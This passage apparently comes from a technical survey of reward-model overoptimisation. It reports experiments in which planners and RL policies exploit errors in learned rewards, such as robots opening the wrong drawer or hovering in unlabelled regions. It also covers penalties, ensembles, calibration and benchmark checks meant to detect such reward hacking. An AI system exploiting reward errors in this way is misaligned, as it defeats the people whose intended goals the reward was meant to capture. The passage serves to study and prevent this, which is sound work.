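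In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, the best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest fitted model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results support very slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The proof also assumes that engineers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about their rewards, which is not true of a robot team that labels whatever its latest policy does.

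### Robots that plan with a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the same kind of curve on simulated robots. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their robots use the reward model to plan while they act, with no further training of the policy. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. A *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour, proposes the next 20 actions.
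2. The program makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to each.
3. It simulates every copy and adds up the learned reward over the 20 steps, giving plan $i$ a score $\hat J_i$.
4. It averages the 256 plans, weighting plan $i$ in proportion to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and the program starts again from the new state.

This method is called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. It weights plans using the exponential formula of the previous section, with the 256 noisy plans replacing the initial policy's rollouts and the *temperature* $\lambda$ replacing $\beta$. At $\lambda = 3$, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores 1 point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At $\lambda = 0.01$, which they call hard search, it gets $e^{100}$ times the weight, so in practice only the top-scoring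 plan counts.

In most of the experiments, the planner uses the simulator's exact physics, which leaves the reward model as the main source of error. The researchers also ran the planner with the true reward to separate the reward model's errors from the planner's weaknesses.

Half-Cheetah and Hopper used 2,000 pairs that crowd workers had labelled, and their labels agreed with the true reward on 73% and 64% of pairs. For three tasks with a simulated arm, the cloned policy learned from ten scripted demonstrations. A program that makes occasional mistakes supplied most of the arm labels, but Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher true reward. The table gives average true reward and, for the arm, the number of successful runs:

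| | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
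| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

Hard search with a learned reward did worse than gentle search in every column, and worse than not planning. The reward model fitted to human labels had the highest held-out accuracy of all the reward models trained, 97%, yet hard search with it never opened the drawer. The cloned policy that the search started from opened it every time.

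Hopper is a partial exception, because hard search also lowered its score when the planner used the true reward. A 20-step plan is too short to show that the robot will later fall over. On the other tasks, hard search with the true reward beat the cloned policy, so the losses there come from the learned reward.

A stronger search method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), did even worse with a learned reward. CEM repeatedly narrows its sampling around the best plans so far. Of the planners tested, it performed best with the true reward, but with a learned reward on the plate task, it scored about 70 and never succeeded.

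The problem also occurs without perfect physics or exact simulator readings. When the planner used a learned physics model, the drawer score fell from 842 with gentle search to 650 with hard search. A reward model that scored camera images was 87% accurate on held-out data, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### The pairs that people called ties

The 300 human labels on the drawer contained very few mistakes. Where the labeller chose a winner, the choice matched the true reward 97.6% of the time. But he called 55 of the 300 pairs ties, and Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to these by fitting new reward models to altered versions of the same data:

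| Labels used | Drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| All 300 pairs, in the order of true reward | 6 of 10 |
| The 245 pairs left after dropping 55 at random | 6 of 10 |
| Only the 245 decided pairs, in the order of true reward | 0 of 10 |

In the last row, the planner never opened the drawer even with perfect labels on every pair the person could decide, so his few labelling mistakes did not cause the failure. The reward model had not learned to rank the pairs that were too close for him to decide. The planner needs such fine distinctions to choose among 256 slightly different versions of one plan, and held-out accuracy on the decided pairs doesn't measure whether the model can make them.

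The smaller number of pairs doesn't explain the failure either, because the planner still opened the drawer in 6 of the ten runs when the researchers dropped 55 pairs at random. With only ten runs per row, the comparison can support the general point about close pairs but can't show precisely how ties do harm.

In recordings of the failures, the arm made a pulling motion about 10 cm in front of the handle. With the 500 synthetic labels, it instead lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that never appeared in the labelled data and kept it there.

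Letting people declare ties is still reasonable, but an engineer who plans to search hard may need to show them closer views or slower replays so they can decide more of the close pairs. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs.

### Where search helped

On the third arm task, opening a window, planning with the learned reward helped at every number of labels. The score rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan did little harm on this task, and the gain from choosing among the noisy plans with the reward model outweighed it. On most other tasks, the noise did more harm than this selection could offset.

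More labels also helped on the drawer task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, the score rose from 899 with gentle search to 948 with hard search. Bakshi and Bose estimate that search starts to help on this task at about 1,200 labels. On the plate task, 2,000 labels were not enough, and hard search cut the score from 977 to 319.

Within each task, true reward followed a curve much like the one for best-of-N in language models, with $d$ now measuring how far the weights were from an even average of the 256 plans. For the two walking robots, true reward rose and then fell, peaking near $d = 1.2$ for Half-Cheetah and 1.0 for Hopper, which correspond to averaging roughly the best 60 and the best 94 plans. In the drawer and plate tasks, with 500 labels, true reward fell as soon as the weights moved away from an even average, so no temperature would have made search worthwhile.

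The curve's initial slope depends on how well the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the planner's own 256 plans. The drawer reward model trained on 500 labels was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores correlated with true reward at only 0.07 on those plans. For Hopper the correlation was 0.66, although its reward model tracked true reward poorly on the labelled data.

### How much an error can cost

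Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on the damage. Let $e_i$ be the reward model's error on plan $i$, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of these errors across the plans. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ relative to an equal share, so that $w_i = 1$ for every plan when there is no search. The distance moved is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

The learned gain from search exceeds the true gain by the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the mean error. An error that affects all plans equally therefore cancels out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can't be larger than the product of the two spreads:

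$$|\text{learned gain} - \text{true gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

If the planner averages the best $k$ of $N$ plans, $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. For example, suppose the learned scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Plans averaged | Distance $s$ | Learned gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
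| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | About 0 |
| Best 1 | 16 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

Picking the single best plan roughly doubles the gain in learned reward compared with averaging the best 64, but it makes the possible shortfall nine times as large. Adding candidates worsens this trade-off, because the top score grows very slowly with the number of candidates $N$, while $s$ grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{N}$.

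The last row describes a worst case, in which nearly all the error falls on the plan the planner picks. Hard search usually does better than that. In 10 of 13 combinations of task and labels, it gained more on average than a cautious rule. But in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true reward, and a robot that replans at each of 150 steps has many chances to reach one.

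The bound also implies that the robot should not search when the errors vary as much as the learned scores, because no weighting of the plans then guarantees any gain. If the errors vary less, the best guarantee comes from weights that are zero below a cut-off score and rise linearly above it, rather than exponentially. These weights maximise learned reward under a chi-squared penalty.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

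A KL penalty charges little for making a rare behaviour common. Suppose training raises the share of some behaviour from 20% of rollouts to 40%, or from 0.1% to 20%. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum p^2/p_0 - 1$, increases much more steeply than KL between the two cases:

| Change in share | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% to 20% | 0.88 | 39.6 |

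Huang, Zhan and colleagues (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) argue that this makes KL too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They replaced it with a chi-squared penalty in a variant of DPO for language models, and proved a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy. Comparable guarantees for a KL penalty alone require data that cover every policy training might reach.

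KL penalties are especially weak when the learned reward contains a few enormous errors. Suppose one rollout in a million gets a mistaken score of 1,000 and the rest score about 0. A policy that produces this rollout once in 200 attempts raises its average learned reward by 5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04. If the mistaken score is a million and occurs once in a trillion rollouts, the same gain requires a KL divergence of less than 0.0001.

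In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied learned rewards with a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy and doing no better than it under the true reward. If the errors in the learned reward are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty for moving away from the initial policy leads to better and better results.

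The two language reward models examined looked light-tailed. Many robot reward models can't produce extreme scores, since their scores run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. But a limited range doesn't make errors independent of what the robot does. Robometer's score is a probability, so its range is limited, yet training on it made the arm open the wrong drawer more often.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a policy penalised for moving away from its starting policy comes close to the best possible one only when the starting policy or the learned reward is already fairly good. On Half-Cheetah, the cloned policy scored 412 and search with the true reward scored 980, so staying very close to the cloned policy would have given up most of the possible improvement.

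In the planning study, every restraint on hard search failed somewhere:

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (KL) weights | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5 of 10) | 211 (0 of 10) | 448 (7 of 10) |
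| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Chi-squared weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6 of 10) | 219 (0 of 10) | 360 (7 of 10) |

At the same temperature, chi-squared weights alone clearly helped only on Half-Cheetah. Bakshi and Bose found that the two kinds of weights gave similar true reward when they were equally far from an even average. Chi-squared weights helped mainly because they stayed closer to that average, so choosing how far to move from it matters more than choosing the penalty.

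Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, which discouraged the policy from leaving the reward model's training data. They trained a network to distinguish the states and actions in that data from those produced by reinforcement learning. They then froze the network, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, and subtracted that estimate from the learned reward. None of the penalty weights they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and they report that the policies became even worse.

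They attribute this to the policy learning to exploit the frozen network as well as the reward model. An ordinary KL penalty avoids this problem when the program can calculate the probability of an action under both policies. But distance from a set of recordings has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong exactly where the policy ends up.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an engineer can distrust behaviour that the models score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five language reward models on the same labels. In some tests, they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. To combine the scores cautiously, they either took the lowest of the five or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average.

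With best-of-N, neither showed any overoptimisation, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. With PPO, both also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's performance.

An ensemble of reward models can't detect a mistake that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that language models still exploited errors common to every member. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the trained policy approaches the one that is best under whatever bias remains.

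The robot results in the table fit this account. The cautious ensemble averages its five models' scores and subtracts one standard deviation. It rescued the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the planner had gone to places the data never covered and the five models disagreed. It barely helped with human labels, because all five models had learned from the same 300 pairs and none of them had learned how to order the pairs the person called ties. Across the study, disagreement between the models underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

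### Setting the search strength from 100 comparisons

To use the bound, an engineer needs to know how large the reward model's errors are on the planner's own plans. Bakshi and Bose estimate this before the robot is put to work:

1. Rank 100 pairs of the planner's noisy plans, and let $c$ be the share that the reward model puts in the same order.
2. Convert this share into an estimated correlation, $\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$.
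3. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or less, don't search. Otherwise, estimate the spread of the errors as $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the learned scores.
4. At every step, use chi-squared weights and set the temperature so that $\lambda s$ equals the estimated spread of the errors.

If the reward model orders 75% of the pairs correctly, the correlation is 0.71 and the standard deviation of the errors is 71% of that of the scores. If it orders only 60% correctly, that figure rises to 95%, and the robot can safely optimise the learned reward only very gently.

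The researchers ranked the pairs by true reward and repeated the procedure with five separate sets of 100 pairs:

| Task | Calibrated search | Cloned policy, no planning |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 357 | 412 |
| Hopper | 539 | 502 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 840 (50 of 50) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 852 (50 of 50) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels | 959 (50 of 50) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |

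Calibration prevented every failure on these arm tasks, including those with human labels, where it turned search off for all five sets. However, the robot would have done better without a planner, partly because the planner still executes the average of 256 noisy plans when search is off. That average scores 852 on the drawer task, compared with 898 for the cloned policy. An engineer could run the cloned policy whenever calibration turns search off. The rule also restricts search more than necessary on the window task, where hard search is safe.

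A real robot has no true reward for ranking the calibration pairs, so a person would have to rank them. When the author who had labelled the 300 drawer pairs also ranked the calibration pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10.

Both authors labelled about 70% of the calibration pairs as ties. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, which made the reward model look better than it was. After a correction for the share of ties, the first author's rankings also led to 10 successes out of 10. This kind of correction can't help if the labeller and the reward model are wrong about the same thing, so the second opinion should come from someone whose labels the reward model wasn't trained on.

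### Picking the best of several actions

Best-of-N selection is the simplest form of search. A general-purpose robot policy proposes several short sequences of actions, and the robot executes the one that scores highest.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a WidowX arm with tasks outside the policy's training data, such as stacking unfamiliar cups. Choosing among 16 candidates raised success from 35% with no selection to 60%, in 40 attempts per method. With an earlier reward model, V-GPS, success was 30%. The reward model in *RoboMonkey* learned from 20 million artificial comparisons, in which the action closer to a human demonstrator's counted as better. In simulation, success rose steadily as the researchers added comparisons.

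In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller reward model on records of success and failure. They gave more weight to the moments when the policy's candidate actions differed most, such as just before a grasp, because the choice hardly matters while the arm crosses empty space. Using the model to choose among candidates raised success by up to 13.6% compared with executing a single sample, in tests that included a real Franka arm.

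With few labels, selection can do harm. Bakshi and Bose tested it with candidates that were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action:

| | Drawer | Plate slide |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy action, no selection | 755 | 878 |
| Best of 16, reward model from 500 pairs | 530 | 375 |
| Best of any number, perfect reward model | 898 | 1,111 |

With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N tested. A robot that improves with 4 candidates may get worse with 64, so engineers need to test the number they intend to use.

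Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, for language models, best-of-N with an imperfect reward model gets worse once N passes a threshold. Their alternative also draws many answers but picks one at random, using a chi-squared penalty to keep the probabilities from concentrating too much on the top scores. With this method, extra answers beyond a certain point neither help nor hurt. On Half-Cheetah and the drawer task in the planning study, however, drawing one plan at random according to the weights did worse than averaging the plans, because a single plan keeps all of its noise.

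### Labelling what the planner does

The most effective remedy in the planning study was to improve the reward model on the kinds of episodes the planner produced. Bakshi and Bose kept the total for the drawer task at 500 synthetic labels but used them in two stages. They fitted a first reward model to 250 labelled pairs of ordinary recordings, used it to guide the planner's search, and applied the other 250 labels to the resulting episodes.

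| Drawer, hard search | Score | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labels on ordinary recordings | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Half the labels on the planner's own episodes | 834 | 8 of 10 |
| The same, with the cautious ensemble | 975 | 10 of 10 |

The last result beats the cloned policy's 898 and is about as good as hard search with 2,000 labels on ordinary recordings. It comes from one task, with labels from a program, but it is plausible because an arm that hovers in an empty corner gets a low label as soon as someone compares it with an arm that opens the drawer.

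A similar attempt by Tien and colleagues, described earlier, failed after 50 rounds of new comparisons. They added the new comparisons to thousands of older ones, whereas here the planner's episodes made up half the data. This may explain some of the difference in results.

Training data may also need to include actions the planner would not have chosen. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) trained reward models for action selection in simulation and found that recordings of random actions improved them more, per scene, than recordings of actions the current selector had picked. A selector mostly executes actions it already rates highly, so its recordings contain few good actions that it underrates.

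## Testing a reward model before training on it

Labelling a planner's own episodes exposes a reward model's mistakes only after a robot has acted on them. Engineers look for mistakes earlier by running the reward model on recordings whose quality they already know. Four kinds of test are common, but a reward model can score well on any of them and still train a robot badly.

### What the usual tests measure

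High held-out accuracy doesn't rule out serious mistakes in a reward model, because the test pairs usually come from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues' reward model for a feeding robot had serious mistakes despite being 97.6% accurate on held-out pairs.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives every gentle landing 0.501 and every hard one 0.500 ranks them perfectly, but a policy gains almost no reward by improving. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on a much less accurate one. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which may reduce this problem.

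*Value-order correlation* (VOC) tests reward models that score every frame. For each successful video, the tester calculates the correlation between the scores and the frames' timestamps, then averages the results across videos. A score that rises in a straight line throughout the video gets a VOC of 1. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that a program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time also gets 1, and that this program scored higher than every reward model in the study.

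The same study includes a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled to show when the robot gains or loses progress. RoboReward-4B had a VOC of 0.81, but its score fell in only 4% of the one-second steps in which the robot lost progress. Robometer had a VOC of 0.83, and its score fell in 26% of those steps. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf. Five of nine reward models lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell. The models had even more trouble with objects placed neatly in the wrong spot, because these look like progress unless checked against the instruction.

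Rank agreement tests whether a reward model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. The usual measure is Kendall's $\tau_a$. If a task has $n$ attempts, and the final scores put $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, then

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

On recordings from unfamiliar scenes, *Robometer* reports a score of 0.64 for its own model and 0.50 for RoboReward-4B. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. Tian and colleagues' comparison with human scores, described earlier, was a similar test.

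Rank agreement ($\tau_a$) can reveal improvements that VOC does not. When the Robometer team added comparisons and failed attempts to the training data, $\tau_a$ rose from 0.31 to 0.64, while VOC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. But every pair counts equally in $\tau_a$, so a reward model can score well while consistently overrating one uncommon kind of failure.

RoboRewardBench, the test set Lee and colleagues built alongside RoboReward, contains 2,831 videos. The reward model being tested gives a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each video. The metric is mean absolute error, the average distance from the correct score. A person checked every label, and no task description appears in both the training and test data. Nearly two-thirds of the videos come from successful demonstrations, so any failures among them were made by changing the instruction or shortening the video.

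RoboReward-8B had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested, but its error reached 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. An average also doesn't show how large the individual errors are. A model with an average error of 0.40 might score many videos slightly wrong, or it might give a 5 to a complete failure in one video out of ten and score the other nine correctly.

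Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, compared their own reward model, Flora-Rewarder, with six general-purpose models. They used three of these tests and a harder one of their own, in which a model has to find the half-second steps where a two-armed robot fails:

| Model | VOC | Rank agreement ($\tau_a$) | RoboRewardBench error | Failure steps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.996 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
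| GPT-6 Astra | 0.997 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.997 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.993 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.986 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.986 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.971 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 3.3% |

All the models are so close to the maximum VOC that the test hardly distinguishes them. GPT-6 Astra has the best rank agreement but found none of the failure steps. This is partly because it rated some failures as lesser faults, since it found bad steps of either kind almost as well as Flora-Rewarder did. Training on human labels of action quality probably helped Flora-Rewarder find these steps, but it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures.

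### Why a low average error is not enough

Better test results of the same kind can't fully solve this problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved why in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They define a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over some distribution of data. A policy's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem has two parts:

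- In a fixed environment, if every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough error guarantees low regret.
- No single level of error is low enough for all data. For any level above zero, there are data distributions for which some reward model meets that level, yet a policy that maximises its reward has high regret.

Suppose a robot arm can either lower a plate, which is truly worth 1, or drop it, which is worth 0. It lowers the plate in 999 of 1,000 recordings. A reward model correctly gives 1 for lowering the plate but gives 1.5 for dropping it. Its average error across these recordings is only 0.0015, yet a policy that maximises this reward drops every plate.

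An average error below 0.001 would rule out a reward model that rates dropping as highly as lowering. Such a model would have an average error of at least 0.001, because it would have to overrate drops by 1 even if it made no other errors, and drops make up a thousandth of the data. If only one recording in a million showed a drop, the average error would have to be below 0.000001 to rule this out. Testing on more recordings with the same mix would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't give drops more weight.

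The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical reward model will contain such an error, or that training will always find it. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from an initial policy. Gleave and colleagues' bound, described earlier, also becomes weak when a policy often does things that are rare in the data.

### How an average hides a dangerous failure

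In the drawer experiments in *CriticHack*, a reward model passed a standard test despite this kind of error. The test uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every success scores higher than every failure.

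The first drawer policy produced 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures in 512 rollouts. Robometer's scores gave these results:

| Comparison | Number of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with all failures | 37,312 | 0.850 |
| Successes with other failures | 30,976 | 0.914 |
| Successes with wrong-object failures | 6,336 | 0.539 |

Robometer is good at telling a success from an arm that achieved nothing, but barely better than a coin toss at telling it from an arm that opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two. Let $n_w$ be the number of wrong-object failures and $n_o$ the number of other failures, and let $A_w$ and $A_o$ be the AUROCs of successes against each kind. Then

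$$\text{overall AUROC} = \frac{n_w A_w + n_o A_o}{n_w + n_o}$$

Wrong-object failures have a weight of 72/424, or about 0.17, so they have little effect on the overall AUROC. Even if every one of them outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. Something close to this happened with the second drawer policy and its trained versions. Across all their rollouts, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

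The researchers found a likely cause by keeping the same video frames and changing the instruction. With the instruction to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. With the instruction to open the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The score depended on the action in the instruction but hardly on which drawer it named. Engineers can repeat this test on stored videos without running the robot.

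### A check on the initial policy's own failures

Breaking the average into kinds of failure is useful, but the AUROC for one kind doesn't show whether training will make it more common. Wrong-object failures increased with the first drawer policy even though successes scored slightly higher. As the earlier calculation showed, what matters under weak optimisation is whether a failure scores above the rollouts it competes with. *CriticHack* turns this into a check that engineers can run before any training:

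1. Run the initial policy.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean reward of the rollouts they compete with. If the failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

For the drawer task, the check compares wrong-object failures with all rollouts. For stacking, where the policy chooses between two positions, it compares them with successful stacks. The researchers applied the check to nine combinations of policy, task and reward. Two of these use Robometer's score on re-rendered video frames, a repair that the next section describes.

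| Task and reward | Mean reward, wrong-object failures | Mean reward, competing rollouts | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
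| Drawer, second policy, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy, re-rendered frames | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | About 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

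(An asterisk marks the two predictions that the researchers made after training. They made the other seven beforehand.)

All nine predictions were correct when the researchers compared each result with training on the true reward. The small rise from 14% to 16% counts as correct because training on true completion produced the same change. This is strong evidence for these two tasks, but the nine cases overlap heavily, since eight use some version of Robometer and all nine involve a robot acting on the wrong object.

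The check needs between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically. On a real robot, a person can label them from video, which takes an hour for 120 rollouts at half a minute each. Bakshi and Bose's calibration for planners similarly tests a reward model on what the robot itself proposes to do.

The main limit of testing a reward model on labeled failures is that someone must already have identified the kind of failure to label. Labels for opening the wrong drawer don't record whether the arm scratches the cabinet. One way to find other failures is to watch the highest-scoring rollouts. Among rollouts from the second drawer policy and its trained versions, most of those that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

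Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 40% chance that 512 rollouts will include an example. The check also predicts only whether a failure will become more common under weak optimisation, not by how much. The effect of strong optimisation depends on the highest scores in each group, which the mean can hide.

### When better benchmark scores lead to better robots

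Benchmarks can still help predict which reward models will train better policies. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned reward models for three simulated arm tasks and saved versions from different stages of their training. They measured each version's error on held-out recordings, then trained policies with that version until the policies stopped improving. More accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

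The real-robot results also link lower benchmark error to better policies. RoboReward-8B has a lower error on RoboRewardBench than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.67 versus 0.91), and it trained better policies on both the monkey and drawer tasks. However, this compares only two learned reward models.

*Robometer* tested versions of its own model on two simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The version trained on comparisons and failed attempts had the best rank agreement, and policies trained on it learned fastest. They needed a quarter to half as much practice as policies rewarded only for success. On the real bowl task, Robometer also beat RoboReward-4B, which has lower rank agreement.

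However, in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with failure types, described earlier, the slightly more accurate reward model trained worse policies. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, compared reward models at very different stages of training. Benchmarks are probably better at ruling out poor reward models than at choosing between two good ones.

These studies also judged the trained policies mainly by their success rates. Success also rose in the drawer experiments, but so did wrong-object failures. A benchmark score can therefore predict a higher success rate without showing which mistakes will also become more common.

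The accuracy a reward model needs also depends on its use. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, the best final scores identified the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, while random choice did so less than half the time. That may be accurate enough for choosing recordings for a policy to imitate. Training a policy on a reward for every step requires more accuracy, because the policy can find behaviour that keeps its score high after it has lost progress.

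### Watching the policy during training

Even a reward model that passes every check needs monitoring once training starts, because the policy may learn behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Training raises the learned reward whether or not the behaviour improves, so engineers need a different measure. Success rate is better, but it didn't reveal the wrong-drawer problem. Engineers therefore need to count particular failures separately, using simulator readings or judgments from people who haven't seen the reward model's scores.

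Small samples can miss even large changes. In an early hardware test for *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training with Robometer, but with only 40 trials per policy, the increase could have been due to chance. The later experiment, with 120 trials per reward, clearly detected the problem.

The choice of measurement matters too. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several monitoring errors from training a simulated humanoid robot with PPO. The rewards were hand-written and the results all come from one sequence of training, so they don't show how often learned rewards cause such problems. But the same errors could mislead engineers who train on a learned reward.

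At one stage, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist. The robot then walked with its waist turned to its 45-degree limit at every step. Every logged statistic looked better than for the corrected policy, including the share of falls (2.8% compared with 5.3%). The share of falls measures real behaviour separately from the reward, but it couldn't show that the waist was twisted.

Relying on an average caused another error. The robot was supposed to lift one leg, and the program made the task harder whenever the average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees), but the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians because it covered ten joints and the whole motion. The program raised the difficulty seven times in a row while the robot kept both feet on the ground. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the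 foot has left the floor. By the same reasoning, someone monitoring a table-setting robot should record the hardest impact when it sets down a plate, because a single impact that breaks a plate hardly changes the average.

Exploration during training can also distort the logged figures. PPO adds random variation to the robot's actions, and this tipped the foot onto its toe often enough that the logged foot height reached 61% to 69% of the target. When Bora ran the policy without the random variation, the robot didn't lift its foot at all.

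In a test of balance, 88% of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2 metres per second from the same side. All the robots had started together, so each push caught them at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would have made the results more precise without correcting this error. When Bora pushed each walking robot at a random moment, the share that fell rose from 3% for the weakest push to 47% for the strongest.

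## Correcting the reward with new information

Monitoring can show that a policy has learned to open the wrong drawer, but engineers need information missing from the original labels to correct the reward that led to this behavior.

### Labels on the current policy's behaviour

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they ran a version that collected labels only at the beginning and then trained against the resulting reward model. A program generated the labels from the true reward, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so labelling mistakes could not affect the results.

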